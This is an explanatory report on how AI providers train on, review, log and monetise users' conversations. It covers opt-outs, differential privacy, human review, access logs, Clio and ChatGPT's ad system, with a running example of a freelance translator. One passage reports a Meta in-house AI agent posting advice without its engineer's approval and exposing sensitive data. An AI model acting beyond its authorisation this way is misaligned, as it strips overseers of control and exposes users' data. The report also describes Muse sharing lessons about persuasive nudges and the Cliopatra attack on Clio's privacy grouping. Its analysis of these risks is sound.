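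Providers generally did not train on business customers' data unless those customers opted in. If an agency uses a business account and Hanneke uses a consumer one, only the agency's side of their negotiation is excluded from training by default.

Several of these findings are now out of date. Meta's announcement of Muse's British launch describes a switch for turning training off and the removal of certain identifiers. King and colleagues found neither clearly stated for Meta's chatbot. Meta offers Muse only to adults in Britain, so the finding about teenagers does not apply to the agent there. Anthropic now describes filters for sensitive data. The findings on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are best read as a record of May 2025, because such terms change often. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), companies mostly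 edit the sections on the data they collect themselves and on particular countries or audiences, chiefly after product launches and regulatory action.

### Anthropic's change of 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only with their explicit agreement. On 28 August it announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow this training. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users in a pop-up window. The change covered Claude Code used through these plans, but not business, government or education customers, or developers using the API.

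Anthropic presented this as a choice, but it could use the data unless people opted out, as the law firm Goldfarb explained to its clients in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to choose, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic requires every existing user to respond to a window, which is much harder to miss than a new paragraph in a privacy policy. But a person who opens Claude to finish a translation will probably want to close the window quickly, which makes her more likely to accept the default. King and colleagues similarly point out that most people leave defaults as they are.

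The setting also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives a retention period of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who do not. Users therefore cannot choose to allow training with the 30-day retention period. The new terms apply only to new or resumed conversations.

Anthropic's two main reasons for the change are that real conversations should help its systems detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless chats, and that they should make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It says the longer retention period supports this work. Both reasons are believable, because a filter's mistakes are easiest to find in the harmless conversations it has wrongly flagged, and a chat deleted after 30 days can't be used in a training run six months later.

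The reasons Anthropic gave for the change do not exclude a commercial one. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic referred it to the company's blog post. King and colleagues describe an industry that has already collected most of the English text on the web and now looks to its own customers for more. Conversations with users are particularly valuable for training an agent because they show what people wanted and whether they accepted the result, which web pages rarely show.

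### Muse's training switch and shared lessons

Meta states that people can choose whether it uses their interactions with Muse to develop and improve its AI, and that the setting is on by default. An Engadget reporter writes in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that she found the switch under "data controls" and turned it off before doing much else.

For people who leave training on, Meta says it removes details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and does not use interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages. An outsider would need access to the training data to confirm this. Arab 48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026) reports, citing Meta's documents, that the training material can include the steps Muse took to carry out a task as well as the conversations.

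The exclusion of private messages could strongly protect Hanneke, because she negotiates by email, but this depends on what Meta counts as a private message. An exchange in which Muse quotes the agency's email clearly contains one. If she later types "fine, take the 9.5", that sentence contains no email, but it reveals the outcome of one. Similarly, Muse would have inferred a note about her lowest rate from emails without copying any of them. It is unclear from Meta's announcement whether the exclusion covers that sentence or the note.

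Reporters have described a second way for what Muse learns from one user to reach others. TIME found internal instructions for Muse to share anonymised insights across its system. According to Business Today's summary of the investigation, agents can share de-identified lessons, including which types of nudges are persuasive. Meta says it removes identifying information before it uses what the agents have learned.

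Meta also says that it does not share a user's data with other Muse agents. The two statements are compatible if a lesson drawn from a user's behaviour no longer counts as that user's data. "Hanneke accepts low offers after eleven" would stay in her virtual machine, while "freelancers respond better to a short message late in the evening" could leave it. This difference matters for her privacy but less for her bargaining position, because the second sentence also describes her.

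The instructions show only what Muse may share, not how often it does so or whether the lessons end up in the weights of a new model or in written guidance for other agents. Such lessons also have harmless uses, such as helping an assistant remind people about a tax deadline without irritating them. But a provider that has learned how to get people to act on a reminder can use the same technique to get them to accept an offer.

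It is also unclear whether the training switch stops this sharing. In describing the switch, Meta refers to interactions that help develop and improve its AI. These could well include lessons about nudges, but Meta does not mention them.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

Turning training off generally applies to ordinary conversations from then on. Several other uses can continue:

- Feedback. Anthropic keeps what users submit about Claude's answers for five years, and its exceptions to an opt-out include material that users report to it. If Hanneke complains about a badly drafted email, the complaint may become training data.
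- Conversations flagged for safety. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic may still process some content after an opt-out. This includes chats that its systems flag for safety review, which it may use to improve the detection of harmful content.
- De-identified analysis. In the policies that King and colleagues read, OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to study how people use their services with aggregated or de-identified data.
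- The agent's own memory. Muse can keep notes on which prompts work on a user without training any model on them.
- Other people's agents. Hanneke's setting does not apply to a project manager who pastes her emails into his own assistant.

The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection authority got X to stop training AI on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected from users. The data included things such as holiday photos that somebody had sent to a friend who had connected the agent. Meta says that when its agent, Muse, processes information about non-users from outside sources, it does not link that information to a Meta account or store it in a way that allows Meta to reasonably identify who it is about.

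Some chatbots also offer temporary chats. In 2025 OpenAI kept these for 30 days and Google for three, and neither used them for training. Temporary chats are better suited to a single awkward question than to a personal agent, which is of little use if it can't remember past negotiations.

Deleting a conversation has a similar limit. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats for future training, but this does not alter a model that has already learned from them. In ordinary training, each step calculates how the weights should change to improve the model's answers on a batch of examples, and then changes them slightly. For a batch of *B* examples, the new weights are

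*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* × (1/*B*) × Σ *g*ᵢ(*θ*ₜ),

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for example *i*, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the model's error on it, and *η* sets the size of the step. Hanneke's conversation is one term in the sum. Even if the provider had recorded that term, subtracting it later would not restore the model she had never influenced, because all the following steps started from weights that her conversation had already changed.

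The reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the conversation, and train again without that conversation. This can be extremely expensive for a large model, and few providers would do it for one translator. Regulators can require something close to it. By 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data used to build them, but it had not yet brought a privacy case against a large developer of language models.

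### Differential privacy and the unit it protects

Since removing a person's influence afterwards is so difficult, researchers have looked for ways to limit it during training. The most rigorous is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single record and any set *S* of possible results,

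Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

The result here is the trained model. A small *ε* (epsilon) means that training would produce much the same models with or without the record. The term *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the bound fails.

At each training step, the usual method shrinks each example's gradient if it is longer than a fixed length *C*, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. It then adds random noise in proportion to *C* to the sum of the gradients, which hides each example's contribution.

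Suppose an observer with access to the finished model thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular passage from Hanneke's emails was in the training data, which means odds of 1 to 99. If *ε* is 2 and *δ* is small enough to ignore, whatever the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. The new odds are therefore at most 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of 7.39 / 106.39, or about 7%. This limit holds whatever method the observer uses to attack the model.

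The protection depends heavily on what counts as a record. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy and released in 2025, has a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Four years of negotiations would fill a large number of such sequences. In the worst case the *ε* of separate records adds up, so for three of Hanneke's sequences together it would be 6. The odds could then grow by a factor of e⁶, about 403, and the observer's 1% suspicion could rise to about 80%. (This is an upper limit, and the actual leak may be much smaller.)

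Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. The same document could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and Sinha and colleagues note that their guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

Per-user protection treats everything one person contributes as a single record. This is closer to what Hanneke would expect from a promise of privacy, but the provider must limit her total influence and usually add more noise or use data from more people. Methods for training on scores also have to choose a unit to protect. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for instance, uses the single prompt, and someone with a personal agent may send thousands of prompts a year. Even a per-user guarantee would cover only Hanneke's own account, and the same rates may appear in the accounts of the agencies she works for.

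By design, differential privacy also has almost no effect on what a provider can learn about users in general. Suppose a provider counts how many of a million users acted on a short nudge after ten in the evening, and the total is 612,000. To protect each user's answer with *ε* = 2, it can add random noise to the total from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with a scale of 1/*ε* = 0.5. The noise will exceed two people in only about 2% of cases. The provider might see 612,001 instead of 612,000 and would still know that about 61% of people respond.

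Hanneke's answer is well protected in this calculation, because nobody can tell from the total what she did. But the provider can now estimate a 61% probability that she will respond, and it could have made the same estimate without her participation. The guarantee covers only the difference her data makes, and the provider would have learned the same thing about late nudges without it. The same applies to the model that has learned from many people what is persuasive.

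A more basic limit is that, in this kind of training, the provider itself collects the original conversations, computes on them and adds the noise. The observer in the formula sees only the finished model. Differential privacy can therefore protect Hanneke from other users of the model, but not from her provider, which still has the emails.

### The cost in quality

Noise that hides individual records also hides some of what a provider wants the model to learn. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and its developers described it in 2025 as the largest openly released language model trained from the start with differential privacy. They used batches of about 518,000 sequences, because the noise does less damage when spread over more examples. In the memorisation test they found no copied text. That test catches only exact or nearly exact copies, so it would miss a fact that the model had reworded.

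The table compares VaultGemma with two models that had no such protection. Gemma 3 is Google's ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. The last two, from Ramesh and colleagues, show the percentage of claims that another language model judged correct in encyclopaedia articles written by the models.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
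|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. It scored 49.4 on the AI articles and 50.3 on the science articles, still well ahead of VaultGemma, but it was about twice as large.

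A provider that wants to learn from its users would probably fine-tune an existing model rather than train a new one. Ramesh and colleagues tested fine-tuning on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using about 20,000 Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original training data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at *ε* = 16 and 31.6% at *ε* = 8, so the model learned nothing measurable about the new topics under the stricter setting. The researchers caution that the small drop from the starting point could be due to chance.

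Their experiment with invented facts suggests why. GPT-2 trained with an *ε* of 13 or less learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of the 15 passes. This result is desirable for Hanneke's 9 cents, but much less so for an assistant that should learn a new tax rule from its users' questions, particularly because the privately trained models often wrote something false when they hadn't learned a fact.

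Çano and Habernal (2025) also found losses in the writing itself. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, they fine-tuned five language models on three text collections at four levels of privacy. At the stronger levels, the models' texts were at least 77% shorter, at least 9% less grammatical and at least 10% less varied in their word pairs. A provider whose agent drafts emails for paying customers would notice losses of that size.

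These drawbacks give a provider good reason to prefer removing names, which takes little effort and hardly affects the model. Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, and Meta's announcement for Muse describes removing certain details. Neither mentions differential privacy. Both safeguards are policy limits, since the company that runs the filter also holds the unfiltered conversations and can change what the filter removes.

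## Access by employees, contractors and internal tools

The company that filters conversations before training also has employees or contractors read some of them, a practice called human review. Reviewers can read only a small fraction of what hundreds of millions of users type, so nobody is likely to read Hanneke's negotiations on an ordinary day. Someone is more likely to read them if she complains about an answer, asks for technical help or types something that a filter flags.

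### Why someone at a provider opens a conversation

The most routine reason is quality review, in which a company asks people to judge the answers in selected chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. As in 2025, Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Deleting a chat from the account does not delete the reviewed copy. If a reviewer read one of Hanneke's chats in December 2026, Google could keep the copy until December 2029, even if Hanneke deleted the chat the same evening.

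Sending feedback can expose more than the answer the user is complaining about. When a Gemini user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google normally retains her chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models. If she then submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and specially trained teams review the material. If Hanneke reports a draft for sounding too stiff, she might unintentionally send a reviewer that day's emails from an agency.

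Abuse investigations usually start when a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flags a conversation. A person then decides whether the flag is correct. OpenAI routes chats in which users plan to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports. These reviewers can ban accounts, so someone at the company must be able to link the text to a user.

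Providers also tend to keep flagged material for longer, partly because some abuse is invisible in a single message. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a retention period of two years for conversations that its systems flag as violating its usage policy, and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

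Debugging and customer support are less dramatic, but they may reveal more of a personal agent's data. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to access content when a user asks for help with her account, and also to troubleshoot faults in the product, which does not require a request from her. Suppose Hanneke's agent sends an agency the wrong rate. The error could come from an old email, a false memory or the model's reasoning, so an engineer would want to see all of them. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days after a user clears them, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It gives no separate period for copies that staff make while fixing a fault. (OpenAI's policy also permits access for legal matters, which can include a court order.)

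Internal AI tools can process conversations without a specific reason to examine each one. A classifier may process every conversation, and an engineer can use an AI agent to search logs or diagnose a fault. In both cases, the program may process far more text than it shows to a person. It could pass on a score, a summary or the original conversation, and each can have its own retention period.

The table compares four companies' terms for their consumer chatbots.

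| Company | Purposes of human review | What the user can switch off | How long copies last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse and security, support and faults, legal matters, model improvement | Model improvement only | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| Google | Service improvement, safety, feedback | Review for improvement, but not for safety | Up to 3 years after review |
| Anthropic | Model improvement, safety | Model improvement, except for flagged chats | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years in training data |
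| Microsoft | Product improvement, safety, suspected violations | No opt-out from human review | 18 months by default for saved chats |

Microsoft says it offers no opt-out because it needs to investigate suspected violations of its code of conduct. It also lets external research organisations review Copilot conversation logs, for instance to study how people look for extremist content. Microsoft has described a version of Copilot for business customers that includes abuse monitoring but gives neither people nor automated review systems standing access to customer data. An ordinary individual subscription does not necessarily include such terms. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* points out that plans such as ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro remain subject to the providers' consumer policies.

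According to one public description, Meta uses trained personnel to review stored recordings and transcripts of voice conversations with Meta AI on its Quest headsets. The reviewers work through monitored systems, and Meta changes the pitch of the voices before they listen. This makes a speaker harder to recognise by ear but does not hide any name or address spoken aloud.

### Phone numbers and selfies in Meta AI chats

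Contractors' accounts suggest that names do reach reviewers. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, relays a Business Insider report based on interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot through two training companies, Outlier and Alignerr. All four said they repeatedly saw personal details such as users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and hobbies in the chats. One, who reviewed thousands of chats each week, estimated that more than half contained personal information. Two had seen selfies that users in the United States and India had sent to the chatbot.

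Users had typed some of these details into the conversation themselves, despite a warning in Meta's privacy policy. In other cases, the workers said, Meta itself had placed personal data next to the chat history, so users couldn't keep details such as a phone number from the workers just by leaving them out of the chat.

Meta replied that it intentionally limits what personal information contractors see and instructs them on how to handle it. This is compatible with the workers' accounts, since contractors could still see a good deal of personal information under such limits. Four workers' recollections can't reliably establish how often personal information appears across all of Meta's review work, but two of the four had done similar work for other clients and considered Meta's tasks more likely to include it.

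Review by contractors could expose someone like Hanneke to her competitors. A company that needs Dutch conversations rated has to find people who read Dutch well, and freelance translators between jobs are obvious candidates. A reviewer who reads that an unnamed patent translator accepts 9 cents may be bidding for the same contracts, and may recognise her from the agencies she mentions.

### Ring's engineers and the recordings of 81 women

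The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, is a better-documented precedent. The FTC alleged in a May 2023 complaint that before July 2017 Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it for their work. Over several months in 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, including cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms.

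A female colleague noticed and reported him. According to the complaint, her supervisor first said that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report seriously only after realising that the man was watching videos of "pretty girls". Ring then fired him. The FTC also alleged that Ring lacked basic measures for detecting improper access until February 2019, and therefore could not know how often others had done the same.

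Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain data, along with models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The allegations never went to trial, but they are still strong evidence because they come from a government investigation and describe specific people and dates.

The supervisor's first answer is the most relevant part for personal agents. An engineer who legitimately opens hundreds of accounts can hide an illegitimate search among them, since both look like work. When an employee watches bedroom videos, the motive is fairly obvious once somebody checks. But if an employee of Hanneke's provider had a sister who ran a translation agency, looking up a single fee would be enough to help her, and it would look like ordinary troubleshooting.

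### The account review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Providers defend some access as a duty to other people. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on what happened inside OpenAI. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it.

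CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it refers a case to the police only if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said that applying its rules too broadly can distress people, for example when officers arrive at their home unannounced, and also raises privacy concerns. After the attack, it contacted the police with information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that OpenAI also found a second account linked to the shooter, despite having a system meant to catch repeat offenders. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

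British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and Altman. The province alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leadership overruled them, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No court has tested this claim. The province also rejects the appeal to privacy, arguing that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public.

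In these accounts, OpenAI and the province disagree about what should have happened after employees read the conversations, but neither objects to employees reading them. A provider that could not read any of the conversations could not have recognised the danger, so sealing a system means giving up at least part of this kind of monitoring.

Such monitoring mostly invades the privacy of people who are not dangerous. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning violence, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so reviewers have to read the conversations of roughly 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous person they find. Having people check the flags first is much better than sending them all straight to the police. But Hanneke could easily be flagged for translating a patent for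 a rifle's trigger, and the reviewer who opened that conversation might also see the fee she was negotiating for the work.

A duty to prevent violence can justify the access needed to do so, but not every other use of the same tools. The provider chooses the classifier's categories, so it could add one for users who seem about to cancel their subscription, and the same people could read the results.

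### Meta's internal agent and Muse's virtual machines

Staff can also gain access by accident. In 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications seen by The Information. The episode exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. According to press reports, the exposure lasted about two hours.

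Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". That could well be true, since people can have access to data for two hours without opening it. Meta would have needed complete records of who opened what during that time to know this, and outsiders would have needed to see those records to check it. The incident is firm evidence that access restrictions can fail without a dishonest employee, but it is not evidence that anybody at Meta read users' private data.

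The agent gave advice where employees look for it, and a mistake in a system's permissions exposed the data without the agent having to extract it. A human colleague could have made the same suggestion, but agents can give such answers far more often, and an employee in a hurry may not check whether a person approved them.

Only company policy keeps Meta's staff from deliberately accessing the virtual machines of Muse users. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse connects to users' email and their financial, health and smart-home data, so the machines can hold all of these. Meta designed Sentinel, the program that checks what leaves the machine, so that the agent cannot override it, but this does not restrict the company's administrators.

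A company might also want exceptions to such a policy, for example when a user asks for help with a broken agent or when it suspects fraud. Each exception requires a working way into the machine, and the policy then protects users only as well as the controls on that access do.

### Access controls when the provider keeps the log

The most basic control companies use to keep their own employees away from user data is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. A support agent might be able to see any user's subscription status but not the content of a chat. Ring allegedly had almost no such restrictions before July 2017, and they would have kept most of its workers away from the recordings. But the provider decides what a job requires. It can create a new role for a team that studies "negotiation outcomes", and the software will, as designed, give that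 team access to Hanneke's fees.

Under time-limited approval, an engineer starts with no access, requests it with a reason and receives it for a set period, such as one hour. This prevents permissions from accumulating over the years as people change teams. But expiry does not undo what the engineer read or copied in that hour, and the person who grants the request works for the same company. Under a two-person rule, a second employee must approve or carry out part of the access, so one curious person cannot act alone. This works well against a rogue engineer but offers little protection against an instruction from management, because both employees report to management.

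An access log records who opened which data and when. OpenAI monitors and logs all access to user content, and restricts it to authorised people who need it for their work. Anthropic describes stricter arrangements, but only for business customers whose data it formerly did not retain. By default, none of its personnel can read these customers' retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled path, and they cannot suppress or modify the access log. For ordinary Claude users, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a small number of personnel involved in model training, who see chats only after the company has unlinked the chats from the user's ID.

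A log deters people only if somebody examines it. If auditors check a random share *p* of all accesses, and an employee makes *n* improper ones, the chance that they check at least one of these is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, an employee who opens 300 accounts has about a 95% chance of having at least one access checked. An employee who looks up only Hanneke has a 1% chance, and the auditor would still have to realise that the stated reason was false. Auditing logs is therefore much better for catching repeated access, like the Ring employee's, than a single valuable lookup.

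Altering a log can be made difficult with a chain of hashes. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. For each new entry *e*ᵢ, the system computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

so every code depends on all the entries before it. If an engineer deletes entry 512 of 10,000, the codes from that point on no longer match. This protects the log against the engineer. The provider, however, can delete the entry, recalculate the remaining codes and present a chain that looks perfect. An outsider would notice only if he or she had kept one of the later codes from before the change. Even an unaltered log is complete only if every route to the data writes to it, and a provider can restore a backup on a machine that does not.

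Regulators can demand records, but getting them may take a long time. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its applications. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the office said that the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI then challenged in court. A company is entitled to contest an order it considers too broad, but the dispute over the documents was still unresolved eight months after the request, even though the case involved a mass shooting. A translator who suspects that somebody looked up her fee would presumably have less success obtaining records.

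Giving the log to somebody else is a more promising solution. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets business customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials. They send the flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and the arrangement requires no review by Anthropic employees.

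This removes much of the conflict of interest, although Anthropic's software still processes the content. The same arrangement would be difficult to offer to individuals. A bank has a security team that can investigate its employees, but Hanneke has only herself, and sending the warning to a private user who is planning an attack would be useless. Individuals would need an independent party to receive the flags and hold the access log. The provider could also notify the user after each human review, perhaps with a delay during criminal investigations.

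### Clio and the study of use without reading chats

Providers can avoid some human reading by studying conversations in groups. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details.

2. The system turns the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones together.

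3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and a language model writes a title and description for each of the others.

4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes those that could identify someone.

An analyst could then learn that many freelancers ask Claude for help with their rates, without opening any of their chats. This is considerably better than giving the analyst a sample of raw conversations. The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

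That test measures whether the descriptions are accurate, not whether they protect privacy. Clio's privacy protections depend on models following instructions and on minimum group sizes, without a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. *Cliopatra* (2026) examines how an attacker could get around these protections by submitting chats that resemble the target's. Clio may then group the target's chat with the planted ones, so that the group appears large enough and its description includes the target's details. In tests with artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew only a person's basic demographics and one symptom recovered their medical history in 39% of cases.

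The attacker needs to see Clio's output, which Anthropic mostly keeps internal, so an employee is a more realistic threat than a stranger. The attack also requires some effort and knowledge of the target. Clio is still a serious, though not reliable, obstacle for a curious employee without access to raw chats.

Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. In one case, Anthropic found and removed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. To do this, it had to trace the conversations back to the accounts, which is possible only while the company keeps the link between the two.

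## Advertising, commissions and the value of predicting a user's choices

Linking conversations to accounts helped Anthropic remove a network of spammers, and it also lets a provider choose advertisements for each user. OpenAI has done this in ChatGPT since February 2026. The ads don't run in Dots, its personal agent, which OpenAI opened worldwide on the ad-free Plus plan. But ChatGPT's ad system is the best-documented case of an AI provider earning money by predicting what its users will do.

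### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the system in October 2026, and the trade press has since questioned them and their colleagues about it. Outsiders have not verified their account. The system has roughly five steps.

1. Reading the conversation. A language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator, separate from the model that writes the answer, summarises the conversation and writes search queries for ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a user who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two.

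2. Adding the past. If ad personalisation is on, the orchestrator also considers information from earlier conversations that OpenAI does not class as sensitive. Someone who has already booked a hotel should not get a hotel ad.

3. Filtering. The system retrieves candidate ads and removes those that break its rules. Because there are millions of requests a minute, OpenAI has turned its written policies into models. One of them has to distinguish a person discussing their own mental illness, where ads are forbidden, from a person studying the subject.

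4. Prediction. Other models estimate whether the user will click on each ad and whether a click will lead to a purchase or sign-up.

5. Auction. The remaining ads compete on relevance and on what the advertisers bid. The system can also decide to show nothing.

The ad need not match the subject of the current conversation. Asad Awan, who leads engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that if the hiking shoes went on sale a few days later, the user might see the discount while asking for help with a work email (*How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*).

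Awan described the pricing as very similar to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a desk maker bids $5 a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, while a chair maker bids $3 and has a 2% chance. The desk maker's ad is worth 5 cents per showing and the chair maker's 6 cents, so the chair maker wins. It pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the desk maker's 5 cents.

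When advertisers pay per click, better predictions of users' choices directly increase revenue. At $4 a click, a thousand ads with a click rate of 1% earn $40. If the system chooses who sees the ads and when well enough to raise the rate to 1.5%, the same thousand ads earn $60 at the same price per click.

### What OpenAI uses and what advertisers receive

OpenAI promises not to sell users' data to advertisers or show them users' conversations. This limits what OpenAI shares but not what it can use itself to choose an ad. The table lists the two separately, based on OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* and its privacy policies.

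| Information | Does OpenAI use it for ads? | Does the advertiser receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | No |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | No |
| Ads the user has clicked or hidden | Yes, if personalisation is on | Only totals of views and clicks |
| General location and language | Yes | No precise location |
| Purchases from the advertiser | Yes, to measure and improve ads | It already has them |
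| Messages the user sends to an advertiser through an ad | The help page does not say | Yes |

OpenAI's US privacy policy has stated since 30 April that the company may receive information from advertisers about what people buy, as PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, found when it compared versions. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* adds that such information helps it show more relevant ads. However, the help page says that OpenAI chooses ads with information "that stays within ChatGPT" and does not list purchases among the signals.

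The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI uses purchases mainly to train the models that predict clicks and sales, without looking up a person's purchases before choosing her ad. The company has not said this clearly. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that advertisers can report purchases and sign-ups through a pixel (a piece of code on their websites) or a direct connection between servers. OpenAI expects these signals to improve both ad matching and the measurement of results.

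*How ChatGPT serves ads* analyses network traffic that one researcher captured on phones whose owners had agreed to it. It reports that each ad's link carries an encrypted token, which the shop's tracking pixel saves in a cookie for 30 days and sends back to OpenAI when the visitor looks at products. One account received six different ads in six conversations on different topics. The researcher could not tell from the traffic whether earlier conversations had also affected which ads appeared.

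Advertisers can also learn about individual users from their clicks. Some of the captured links included the campaign's name, such as one for flights to Beijing, so the airline could tell which visitors to its website had come from that ad. If a visitor then logs in or buys a ticket, the airline can record under her name that she responded to the ad. This is ordinary in online advertising, and harmless for flights. It would matter more if an advertiser could aim a campaign at freelancers who are short of work, because each click would then identify the visitor as one of them. OpenAI lets advertisers suggest where an ad might fit but says these suggestions do not guarantee placement, and it has promised guardrails against narrow targeting.

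OpenAI may separately share cookie or device identifiers with marketing partners for users who do not opt out, a spokesperson said, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. Under OpenAI's policy, the purpose is to promote its own products on other websites. The policy does not authorise sales of data, so EMARKETER seems to go too far in calling this a departure from the promise never to sell users' data to advertisers.

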